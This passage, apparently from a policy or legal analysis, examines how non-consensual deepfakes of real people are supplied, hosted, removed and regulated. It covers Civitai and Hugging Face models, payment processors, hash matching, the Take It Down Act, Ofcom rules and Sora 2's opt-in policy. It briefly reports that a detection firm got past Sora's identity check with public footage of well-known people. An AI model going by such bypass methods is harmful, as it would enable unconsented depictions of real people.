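Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute supply the most detailed count for images. They used Civitai's public data to find every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". Up to December 2024 they found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each.

Researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. About 2,080 of these models depicted real people, nearly all of them women.

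Downloads don't measure how many fakes were made, because many people may have downloaded adapters they never used, or used only for harmless pictures. But the count of these adapters doesn't depend on one method. Using a different method, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records for 33,804 adapters, about 15 per cent of all the adapters there. Civitai therefore needed no new technology to find most of these models, because its database already labelled them.

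Uploads were also concentrated. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a model with the "Celebrity" tag, one had uploaded 975. Closing the busiest accounts would have been a cheap way to slow the supply, although about half of the uploaders had shared only one such model.

Civitai's rules at the time permitted most of this. The site banned suggestive pictures of real people, but in practice applied the ban only to the pictures it displayed. Someone could upload an adapter trained on nude photographs of an actress if the sample pictures showed her clothed. Civitai was much stricter about children, which shows that it could enforce a rule against a kind of model when it chose to. Hawkins and colleagues found no models made for photorealistic pictures of minors, and the site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material.

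### Paid requests

From October 2023, Civitai also let users commission models by posting a "bounty". They described the model they wanted and offered a reward for the best entry, paid in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per 1,000. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes one request for a model of a person with no significant public presence online.

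*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 bounties posted up to January 2025. It identifies 323 requests for a real person's likeness, 289 of them for a woman's. Only 24 were openly sexual. That figure probably understates the sexual use, since most bounties were for adapters, and a user can combine an adapter of a clothed actress with another that draws naked bodies.

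The 323 bounties paid $5 to $6 on average, or perhaps $1,700 in total, not counting any private payments between users. Civitai would have lost very little by refusing them. It banned requests for likenesses of real people in August 2024, but they kept appearing.

The site also had a notice for these requests, which told users to keep the images clean and gave the person depicted a way to ask for removal. It was missing from 14 per cent of the non-sexual requests and 42 per cent of the sexual ones. Even with the notice, a woman could object only if she came across a stranger's bounty for her likeness. In four cases the requester said the person was himself or his spouse. Civitai had no way to verify this, a problem that a live consent check would solve.

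### The payment companies step in

Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month by late 2024 and had raised over $5 million from investors, but it depended on other companies to process card payments. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned depictions of incest and certain fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

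This wasn't enough for Civitai to keep its card processor. On 20 May 2025, the site announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, but the processor left a day early, according to the site's notice *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*.

On 22 May, Civitai said it would remove every model and image based on a real person, whether or not the person was famous or the content was sexual. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment partners.

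The announcement also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which had become law that week in the United States. The Take It Down Act deals with intimate images, so it hardly explains why a site would delete a non-intimate depiction of Indiana Jones, and the payment companies' demands are a much better explanation.

Many users moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art. In July it too restricted celebrity and pornographic models, again citing payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

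Payment processors are strong gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, because a business with ordinary customers can't easily do without cards. Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers, but changed its rules to get card payments back. The processors achieved in about a month what the site's half-enforced policies had not achieved since 2023.

Payment processors are also unaccountable and inconsistent. They offer no appeal to a woman when they ignore a site that depicts her, or to an artist whose lawful work disappears. According to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, the processor Stripe was handling payments in 2023 for sites that people used to make non-consensual pornography, while refusing to serve lawful sex workers. Processors also have no power over a site that charges nothing.

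### Where the deleted models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them, and users organised on the chat service Discord to copy as many as they could. Some used software that transferred models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, while Civitai had deleted at least 50,000.

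The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find one by searching for an actress's name. A separate website listed the original names and sample pictures and linked to the disguised files.

It is unclear whether these files broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a policy against content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and conclude that adapters of real people probably violate it. 404 Media quotes a ban on sexual content made without consent, but found no rule that explicitly forbade models of real people. An adapter that could produce a sexual picture but hasn't yet isn't obviously sexual content. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions.

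In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites for image models that openly advertised uses the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting copies and versions separately. About 12 per cent were still available through CivArchive after their original hosts had banned them. CivArchive lists models from other sites and links to stored copies, many on Hugging Face. It publishes no content policy.

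A large group of models arrived at CivArchive from Civitai on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. This may have been one bulk copy by the archive rather than a mass migration, as Wang and colleagues call it, since thousands of developers would be unlikely to move on the same day. Developers kept uploading to Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 new models of these kinds in April and 446 in May.

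### Hoverboards and free files

Even if a hosting site can prevent misuse cheaply, a victim needs a legal claim against it. Catherine Sharkey's argument about online marketplaces might supply one. In *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022), Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that product liability has expanded whenever a new kind of risk appeared, first with cars and now with online shopping, and that judges justified each expansion by the need to prevent harm. In her view, courts that hold online marketplaces liable are treating them as cheapest cost avoiders.

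Her examples involve Amazon, which lets other businesses sell through its site. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals panel held Amazon strictly liable for a defective dog leash that had injured a woman and whose seller had disappeared. According to a Best Lawyers article that criticises the decision, the panel reasoned that Amazon was the only company in the chain that the woman could reach, and that liability would encourage it to make products safer. The panel also reasoned that Amazon could keep defective goods out of circulation better than a customer could, and could recover the cost of compensation through its charges. The full court later set the panel's ruling aside.

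California courts have accepted similar reasoning. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a state appeal court called Amazon an "integral part" of the business of producing and marketing the goods on its site. Another appeal court followed *Bolger* in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), which concerned a hoverboard from an outside seller. Dolan Law Firm's *Amazon Product Liability Case California* (2024) reproduces the text of *Loomis*.

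Courts in other states disagree. Janger and Twerski, in *Functional Tort Principles for Internet Platforms*, complain that courts have relied on rigid definitions to limit the duties platforms owe. The law firm Buchalter (2026) says the law is still unsettled, but that courts increasingly allow claims when the platform played a significant part in the sale.

Some of the reasons in *Oberdorf* apply to a site that hosts adapters. The uploader is often as hard to find as the leash seller in that case, and the site can remove the file. But a site that gives files away cannot fund compensation by adding a small charge to each sale. It would have to raise the money from paying members or business customers, most of whom have nothing to do with adapters of real people.

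Removing a file also achieves less than withdrawing a product. When Amazon stops selling a hoverboard, people who already own one can't make more, but anyone who has downloaded an adapter can still give away perfect copies after it is removed.

Section 230 is a further obstacle to suing a host. An adapter is a file of numbers that a user supplied, so the host can argue that it is like any other user's post. A victim could reply that nobody reads an adapter and that it works as a tool. Even so, the host has a better defence than Amazon had with hoverboards, which aren't information.

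Sharkey's argument fits Civitai best where the site did more than store files. It generated images for users, sold the currency they used for bounties, and ranked creators of celebrity models on a leaderboard. Those activities resemble Amazon's part in a sale much more than Hugging Face's storage of a disguised file called "Test model" does.

### The hosts' side of the argument

A general-purpose host can reasonably object that it can't inspect every model. Hugging Face had over 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues wrote. In their sample of its more popular image models, fewer than 4 per cent depicted real people, so a reviewer would have to check about 26 models, on average, to find one.

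Software can do much of the searching for prohibited uses. Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to search for them in models' names, tags, descriptions and sample pictures. Human reviewers checked 500 of its results and found that about 88 per cent of the labels it assigned were right, and that it had assigned about 94 per cent of the labels it should have. But GPT-5 can't classify a file with no description, and four-fifths of the Hugging Face collections that stored CivArchive's copies had a blank description or none.

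Blank descriptions are a clue. The copies were uploaded by 424 accounts, few enough for a small team to examine, and a third of the collections held more than 100 model files each.

Hash matching would be cheaper still. Civitai gave each model a hash, and Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet with the hashes of the deleted models. Hugging Face could automatically compare uploads with such a list. Uploaders could avoid a match by altering the file slightly, but they would have to do this for every model.

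Hosts can also defend open sharing as useful for research and art. Researchers could count the models of real people only because Civitai made its data public. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found some of the trade moving to private messages and temporary file-sharing links, where abuse is harder to measure. This is a good reason to give researchers access to records, but hosts can do that without offering every adapter to the public.

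A total ban also removes some lawful work. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well have used them for satire. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would have hosts ask for evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person. People who want pictures of themselves would lose little, since they can keep their adapters private. A host could make an exception for political satire, but it would then have to decide which politicians and pictures qualified.

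The most serious objection is that people will get the same models elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the anonymous forum 4chan, identifies 864 adapters of particular people. Nearly all the sexual models shared there came through an archive, and 63 per cent of those on the archive had disappeared from their original host at least once. Deletion therefore often fails, but this figure does not measure how often, because people on a forum share links that still work, and a model that vanished for good would not appear in the sample.

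Other evidence suggests that Civitai's ban reduced the supply. Medeiros and colleagues followed a 4chan community for 165 days, starting in June 2025, and found 156 adapter files for 141 female celebrities. In December 2024 alone, users had uploaded almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models to Civitai. The 4chan community is only part of the market, but it would take many forums like it to replace Civitai.

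A smaller supply of adapters doesn't necessarily mean fewer fakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three sites where people share sexual deepfakes, and compared the deepfakes with other pornography on the same sites. It found that activity on these sites increased after the passage of the Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepFakes in May 2025. The data run to the end of September, four months after Civitai's ban. If the ban reduced the number of fakes on those sites, other changes more than offset the reduction.

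One likely reason is that existing adapters still worked. An archive can preserve a model of an actress indefinitely, but a man who wants to depict a former colleague whom nobody has modelled has to train an adapter, pay someone else to train one, or use a tool that needs only one photograph.

A commercial service could stop a user from training an adapter on someone's likeness by checking for consent first. The check would also have to cover sellers outside the large sites, since Wang and colleagues found one commission business that advertised through 668 models and had completed 914 orders. If the user trains the adapter at home, a hosting site can still refuse to distribute it, but by then the user can already make pictures with it.

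## Platforms where fakes are posted and advertised

A posting platform can act on a fake no matter which model produced it. It can block the upload, hide the picture from searches, close the account that posted it and look for copies.

A platform can act only after a fake has been made, and removing the picture from one site leaves it on the creator's phone. Moderators also can't tell from the picture whether the person in it agreed. Facebook and Instagram largely avoid that question because they ban most nudity. X allows adult nudity if it was made and shared consensually, so its moderators have to judge whether the person consented.

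### How hash matching works

A platform can block copies of a picture without keeping the picture. Software shrinks the picture, discards the colour and measures its broad pattern of light and dark, then turns that pattern into a string of numbers called a hash. When someone uploads a file, the platform hashes it the same way and compares the result with a list of hashes of known pictures. If the new hash is close enough to one on the list, the platform blocks the upload or sends it to a reviewer.

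PDQ, an algorithm that Meta has published, gives each picture a hash of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places, as expected by chance. Meta suggests treating two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in 31 places or fewer, which lets the software recognise a copy that someone has resized or saved at lower quality. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel does, so it can match only exact copies.

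The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, a free service for adults. A woman selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which calculates its hash, so the picture never leaves her device. StopNCII adds the hash to a database, and participating companies compare it with what their users upload. Ofcom calls StopNCII the market leader and recommends that services use such a database.

This works well for a woman whose former boyfriend threatens to publish a real photograph. She may have her own copy, which she can register before he posts anything. It works less well against synthetic fakes, because she needs a copy to hash and usually doesn't have one until somebody publishes the fake or sends it to her.

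Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, warn that people can easily edit a picture and upload it again without triggering a match. It is even simpler to use a generative model to make a new fake from the same photograph, because the new fake has its own hash, which isn't on any list. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexual images on X, recommends that platforms also look for repeated targeting of the same person. To do that, a platform would have to compare faces or names as well as files, and it would need to hold data about the people being targeted, who least want it held.

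### Section 230 and the copyright exception

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a platform from liability for its users' posts even after the victim has complained. Someone had put Kenneth Zeran's phone number on fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and he said AOL had been too slow to remove them. The court reasoned that if complaints could make a platform liable, it would have an incentive to remove anything people complained about.

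The statute also protects a platform that removes material in good faith, so a person who posted a sexual fake usually can't win damages from the platform for deleting it.

Intellectual property is an exception. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a platform can avoid paying damages for its users' copyright infringements only if it promptly removes the material after a valid notice. Damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

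Courts disagree about whether the exception also covers the right of publicity. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia said it does and let a television newsreader sue over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal law, so it excludes the right of publicity, which comes from state law. An actor whose face appears in an unlicensed advertisement may therefore have a claim against the platform in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco. Neither ruling helps a woman much if a former colleague shares a fake of her for free.

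### Fifty nude pictures on X

Qiwei and colleagues tested how much the copyright exception mattered. They generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and used face recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture from ten new X accounts, 50 posts in all, and waited at least ten days to give X time to find the posts by itself. Then, posing as the women, they reported 25 posts as copyright infringements and the other 25 under X's rule against non-consensual nudity.

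| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Fastest removal | About 13 hours | None |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X did less than its nudity policy required, which was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted such a picture.

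The test was small, and the 25 copyright removals weren't independent. X removed the images in batches, taking down every copy of a given woman's picture within minutes of one another, so there were probably closer to ten decisions than 50. Even so, if the type of report made no difference, five successes and five failures would match the two types of report perfectly only about once in 252 tries. Popularity doesn't explain the result either, since posts in both groups averaged fewer than ten views.

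X evidently had the staff and software to remove a reported nude within about a day, but it lacked a reason to do so for the women who complained about nudity. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," the lead researcher told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*.

Copyright is still a poor tool for getting fakes removed. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A Law of One's Own* (2024) that the DMCA exists to protect copyright holders, and the person in a picture often doesn't hold the copyright to it. X also passes the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, which could be dangerous if that person is a violent former partner. In trial runs before the main test, reporting one copy never led X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both.

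### The 48-hour removal duty

The Take It Down Act gives victims of sexual fakes a power similar to a copyright holder's. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image, real or synthetic, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or someone acting for them. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".

The duty covers services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, according to Inside Privacy (2026). It excludes email, broadband providers and sites that mostly publish material they choose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, enforces the duty and considers messaging apps covered. But an app with end-to-end encryption can't read the messages it carries, so it will struggle to look for copies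 of an image.

A platform that breaks the rule risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026). If the agency counted each ignored request separately, the 25 reports that X ignored in the audit could have cost it about $1.3 million under the new law. Victims wouldn't necessarily receive any of that money, and the Act doesn't give them a right to sue the platform.

A cropped or mirrored copy arguably isn't "identical," and a new fake of the same woman certainly isn't. In its guidance, the FTC tells platforms to find duplicates and advises them to consider hashing, and to share the hashes with StopNCII or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children where appropriate. Because sharing is optional, a woman may have to send a separate request to every platform where the picture appears.

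The 48-hour deadline is also long compared with the time a post draws most of its attention. Qiwei and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fake gets half of its views in the first 12 hours, half of the remainder in the next 12, and so on. If the victim reports it after a day and the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it, the fake will already have received about 98 per cent of its views. Removal within an hour of the report would prevent about 24 per cent of them. Delay matters much less for a picture that people keep finding through search engines for years, because most of its views are still to come.

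Removal on request also does nothing for victims who never request it. In the earlier worked example, with $50 million of harm, the removal duty would avoid $2.5 million if one victim in ten complained and removal avoided half of the harm to her. Screening uploads avoided $15 million. The removal duty costs platforms little partly because victims themselves find the fake, document it, report it and check whether it has come back.

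### What the FTC has done so far

In the week before the duty began, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of it. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about platforms that ignore a request or offer no way to make one.

The agency soon sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. According to the FTC (2026), the companies appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images from their sites. The agency told them to comply immediately or face possible legal action.

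The duty to remove images on request is poorly suited to nudification companies. A site could technically comply by adding a request form and answering it, while still generating fake nudes of anyone whose photograph a customer uploads. If it sends the image privately to the customer, the woman in the photograph won't know there is anything to ask the site to remove.

Since then, the FTC's visible work has mostly been publicity. It published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) in September and scheduled a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). By early December 2026, about six months into the removal duty, it did not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine against any platform under that duty, or to have published the number of complaints it had received. It may have undisclosed investigations under way.

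Before enforcement began, experts questioned whether the FTC had the resources for the work and would make it a priority, according to CyberScoop. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, also expected companies close to the Trump administration, particularly X, to face few consequences whether or not they complied. Her prediction is hard to test because the FTC has not yet penalised anyone.

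The evidence is better on whether platforms built the forms. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked 16 services, repeating the check three times in the week up to the deadline. It found some way to report synthetic intimate images on every service except Apple's App Store. Some were awkward to use. Bluesky, for example, appeared to accept reports only from people with an account, although the FTC says that the Act also protects people without one. Advertisements for paid removal services could push the official forms down a victim's search results.

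The X audit showed that a platform can have a working form and still not act on what people submit. Nobody seems to have repeated that audit since the duty took effect, and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (November 2026) still relies on the 2024 results. Outside researchers have even less room to test for sexual images of children. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the United States has no exemption for approved organisations to check whether an AI system can produce them.

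### Ofcom's hash-matching measures

Britain has gone further than the United States by asking platforms to look for known images before anyone complains. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, recommends that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. The measures came into force on 30 September.

They apply to services with a medium or high risk of this abuse, including small ones if the risk is high enough, according to the *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice*. They also cover search services that repeatedly return known abusive images, which helps because a search engine can make an image harder to find even when the site hosting it ignores every request to remove it.

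A company may choose another method, but it must show that the method works. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026), a record of parliamentary business, describes the accepted alternatives as "demonstrably equivalent tools". The measures refer to perceptual hashing, which tolerates small changes to an image, so they should catch slightly altered copies as well as exact ones. After a match, Ofcom expects the service to decide whether the image is illegal, which gives some protection to a lawful picture wrongly added to a database.

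| | US removal duty | UK hash-matching measures |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A request to that platform | The service's risk of intimate image abuse |
| What the platform does | Removes the image within 48 hours and looks for known identical copies | Compares images with a hash database, or uses an equally effective method |
| Slightly altered copies | Probably not covered | Covered if the software finds a match |
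| New fakes of the same person | A new request each time | Missed until somebody adds the hash |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue |

The British approach requires less of the victim, who can register one hash and have every participating service check for it. Ofcom says British legislation has also introduced a 48-hour removal requirement. Hash matching can therefore work alongside a removal deadline.

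Ofcom has enforced the measures more visibly than the FTC has enforced its duty, although Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok has been slow. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) focuses on pornography and messaging services. By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography services, which it decided not to name. It reported that several services were adopting StopNCII's system.

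Several others had responded by blocking visitors from Britain. Fewer people in Britain can then see the images, but people elsewhere still can, and a British woman whose picture is on such a site may find it harder to check whether it is still there.

### False reports and lawful pictures

A short deadline encourages platforms to remove content before considering whether it is lawful, which is what the court in *Zeran* feared. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the Take It Down Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. A platform may be fined for ignoring a valid request, but according to the law firm ZwillGen, it is protected if it removes a lawful picture in good faith.

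Platforms have a much stronger incentive to remove posts than to keep them. If keeping a post were worth one dollar to a platform, and ignoring a valid removal request always cost it $53,088, the platform would do better to remove the post whenever the chance that the request was valid exceeded about one in 53,000. If the FTC penalised only one in 1,000 ignored valid requests, the threshold would still be about one in 53, so the platform would remove posts even when it thought most requests were false.

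The X audit is usually cited as proof that platforms need legal pressure, but it also supports critics of that pressure. X removed 25 pictures because of copyright notices from nonexistent women, whose addresses the researchers had generated at random. X was right to remove what looked like abusive nudes, but a malicious person could have sent the same kind of notice about somebody else's lawful picture.

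People already use copyright notices in this way. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit between two Miami publishers of photo books about dog breeds. One accuses its rival of hiring a contractor to get its pages banned from Meta's platforms by filing copyright notices in its own name. The contractor allegedly offered to withdraw the notices if the publisher took its pages down for 30 hours, so he could collect his fee.

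A dog book should be safer from wrongful removal under the Take It Down Act, because a reviewer can see that it contains no nudity. The danger is mostly to lawful sexual pictures. Pfefferkorn worries about trans people and about sex workers who publish pictures of themselves. A hostile former partner or a competitor could claim to be the person shown, and the platform would have two days to find out whether the claim was false. She also fears for political speech. President Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

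The DMCA lets the person who posted removed material send a counter-notice, after which the platform can restore it, and makes people liable for knowingly false notices. The Take It Down Act requires removal requests to include a signature and a statement of good faith, but it has no similar process for someone whose picture is removed. Perkins Coie's *Another Take on the TAKE IT DOWN Act* reports that speech and privacy advocates criticised the Act for failing to guard against abusive requests.

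None of this justifies returning to the situation in 2024, when X could ignore every complaint. Congress could keep the deadline and add a right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests. A platform could also hide a reported picture at once, notify the person who posted it, and restore it if they show that it is lawful. Under this system, a sex worker might lose a few days' income because of a false report, but a victim could lose far more if the platform left a fake online while it investigated.

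Nobody can say how common wrongful removals are, because platforms haven't had to publish the figures. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Pfefferkorn asks them to include Take It Down Act requests in their regular transparency reports. She also doubts whether the Act's duty to find duplicates is constitutional, and a court may narrow that duty, which saves victims more work than any other part of the Act.

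### Advertisements and app stores

A platform can act much earlier against advertisements for nudification tools than against posted fakes, because stopping an advertisement may prevent a fake from being made. The platform knows which account is paying and can check advertisements before showing them, and there are far fewer advertisements than ordinary posts.

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI nudification apps, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta said that Joy Timeline had repeatedly got round its advertising checks. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites Indicator's article on the case, which called the apps "a noxious network of AI nudifiers".

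Meta had been selling Joy Timeline the advertisements at issue in the lawsuit. Alexios Mantzarlis had found more than 8,000 advertisements for CrushAI on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025, and reported that about 90 per cent of the visitors to its site came from Facebook or Instagram. If so, Meta was an unusually strong gatekeeper, because a nudification company can put its tool on a new website in a day but can't easily replace the source of nine-tenths of its visitors.

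Some advertisers are harder to recognise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2025 report about a digital fashion start-up that ran advertisements on Meta for an AI app with an "undress" option. An advertisement for an app that lets people try on clothes can look harmless, so a reviewer may have to test the app as well as read the advertisement.

App stores are in a better position to prevent likeness misuse, since Apple and Google review apps before listing them and their rules already forbid it. Yet in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make women in photographs appear nude or nearly nude. Many were in both stores. Together, the apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and earned about $117 million.

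Those totals overstate the demand for nudification, because many of the apps were general image generators or face-swapping tools with lawful uses. But they do show that the stores had a financial interest in the apps. At the usual commission of 15 to 30 per cent, Apple and Google would have earned roughly $18 million to $35 million if all the sales had gone through their payment systems.

After the watchdog's report, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google suspended several. The watchdog had tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of women, so Apple and Google could have run the same test before listing the apps. They would need to repeat it from time to time, because a developer can add an undressing feature on its own servers after an app passes review.

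## The people depicted

The person depicted could also prevent some of the harm. She can try to hide her photographs, look for fakes, report them, refuse permission in advance or sue. Most of these measures work only after somebody has published a fake. Hiding photographs works earlier, but it can mean giving up a good deal of ordinary life.

### Keeping a face or voice private

It is close to impossible for people to prevent fakes by keeping every photograph of themselves away from everyone. Several of the victims described earlier had not made their pictures public or had little say over them. The men who made the fakes used a family photo from a private Facebook account, portraits from a school yearbook and a father's pictures of his daughter as a child. Privacy settings keep out strangers, but friends, relatives and classmates also make sexual fakes.

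Leaving social media is also a burden. When reports of deepfakes in schools spread through South Korea in August 2024, many girls and women deleted their photographs. They gave up something they valued, and anyone who had already saved the pictures still had them. A singer or a television presenter can't withdraw at all, because being seen is part of the job. In the earlier worked example, monitoring cost each potential victim $60 a year. Staying out of photographs has no market price, but most teenagers would probably pay more than $60 to avoid having to.

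Software can give people a little protection. PhotoGuard, which researchers at MIT released in 2023, makes faint changes to a photograph that disrupt image-editing models. The user has to treat each picture before posting it, and the tool can't protect pictures that are already online or that other people took. In 2024, other researchers showed that fairly simple processing could defeat similar tools that artists use to prevent imitation.

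Voice fraud is an exception, because cheap precautions can prevent the loss. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word that a caller must give. Before sending money, a firm can call back on a number it already has. Suppose each call costs $3 and a firm makes 1,000 large transfers a year (invented figures). The calls would cost $3,000 a year, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss like the British firm's $243,000 every 81 years.

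Precautions such as agreeing on a secret word protect the person who might be deceived, but the person whose voice a thief copies can do very little. A frightened parent may also forget to ask for the secret word.

### Looking for fakes and reporting them

YouTube's likeness detection helps people find fakes of themselves, but they must first give YouTube footage of their face. YouTube opened it in October 2025 to creators in its Partner Program, which pays people who have built up an audience, and later extended it to other groups, including politicians and journalists. To enrol, a creator sends YouTube an identity document and a short video of their face. Software then searches uploaded videos for that face and shows the creator any matches, which they can ask YouTube to remove.

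A YouTube executive said in late 2025 that creators who reviewed their matches mostly decided to leave the videos up. That is a good reason to ask the person depicted, since software can find a face in a video but can't determine whether the person minds.

To enrol, creators must give biometric data to Google, which owns YouTube and is one of the largest AI developers. In return, they get help on one platform, after a video has been uploaded. At launch the tool looked for faces but not cloned voices. It also does little for most victims of sexual fakes, because YouTube bans pornography and people post such fakes elsewhere. Schoolgirls targeted by these fakes are also too young to enrol.

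An adult who has a copy of a fake intimate image can use StopNCII to avoid some of the work of reporting it. Otherwise she has to report it to each platform separately. Suppose a fake appears on ten sites, each report takes half an hour, and she then spends ten minutes a week checking each site for a year. This would take her about 92 hours, or more than two working weeks. Reporting accounts for only five of those hours, so better forms would save her little time unless the platforms also looked for new copies.

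An actor can leave the job of finding misuse of their likeness to an agent, a lawyer or a monitoring company, which can search for many clients at once, but a schoolgirl has to do it herself or tell an adult about the pictures, which many young victims never do.

### Opt-in, opt-out and Sora 2

Any service that can depict real people needs a rule for those who have neither agreed nor objected. An opt-out rule lets the service depict them until they object, while an opt-in rule requires their agreement first.

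Whether the rule is opt-in or opt-out determines who has to register a choice. Suppose a service could depict 100 million people, of whom 1 per cent would like it to, and that registering takes five minutes (these figures are also invented). The million willing people would spend about 83,000 hours registering under opt-in, while the other 99 million would have to spend about 8.25 million hours registering their refusal under opt-out. In practice most of the 99 million would never have heard of the service, which would treat their silence as permission. Anyone who did opt out would have to do so again with every new service.

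OpenAI has tried both opt-out and opt-in rules. When it added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. Six months later, its video generator Sora 2 required living people to opt in through the cameo feature. Someone who recorded a cameo could choose who could use it and remove videos that included it.

Sora's opt-in rule didn't always work. Users made videos with the voice and face of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours by using public footage of well-known people. Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. About three weeks after the launch, he, the union, two large talent agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened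 its safeguards. Someone without a union or an agent would have had to get the company's attention alone.

OpenAI treated the dead differently from the living. At launch, it let users depict historical figures without anybody's permission, and some made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Zelda Williams, daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. In mid-October, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request. It said representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it to exclude those figures too.

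That left the living with an opt-in rule and the dead with an opt-out rule that their relatives had to invoke. The difference is partly justified, because a dead person can't consent and requiring permission from heirs would let them veto unflattering history. But the grieving relatives of someone who recently died are poorly placed to monitor every video service.

In March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. A refusal registered with one company's product doesn't automatically apply to another's, so people who had negotiated with OpenAI might have to start again elsewhere.

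Opt-out makes more sense when most uses are harmless. YouTube could hardly require permission from everyone who walks through the background of a holiday video, so it is reasonable to expect people who object to a video to say so. Generating a realistic new video of a private individual is different, because there is rarely a good reason to do it without asking them.

### Suing under state law

A person who has refused permission needs a way to enforce the refusal. In the United States, the main tool is the right of publicity, which works well for famous people whose likenesses are used in advertisements. The basketball player LeBron James is suing the makers of an AI sports-betting app for allegedly promoting it with AI-generated pictures of him, according to gen-ai.news' *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him* (2026). He has a company to sue, the alleged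 use is plainly commercial, and his endorsement fees can help a court estimate the damages.

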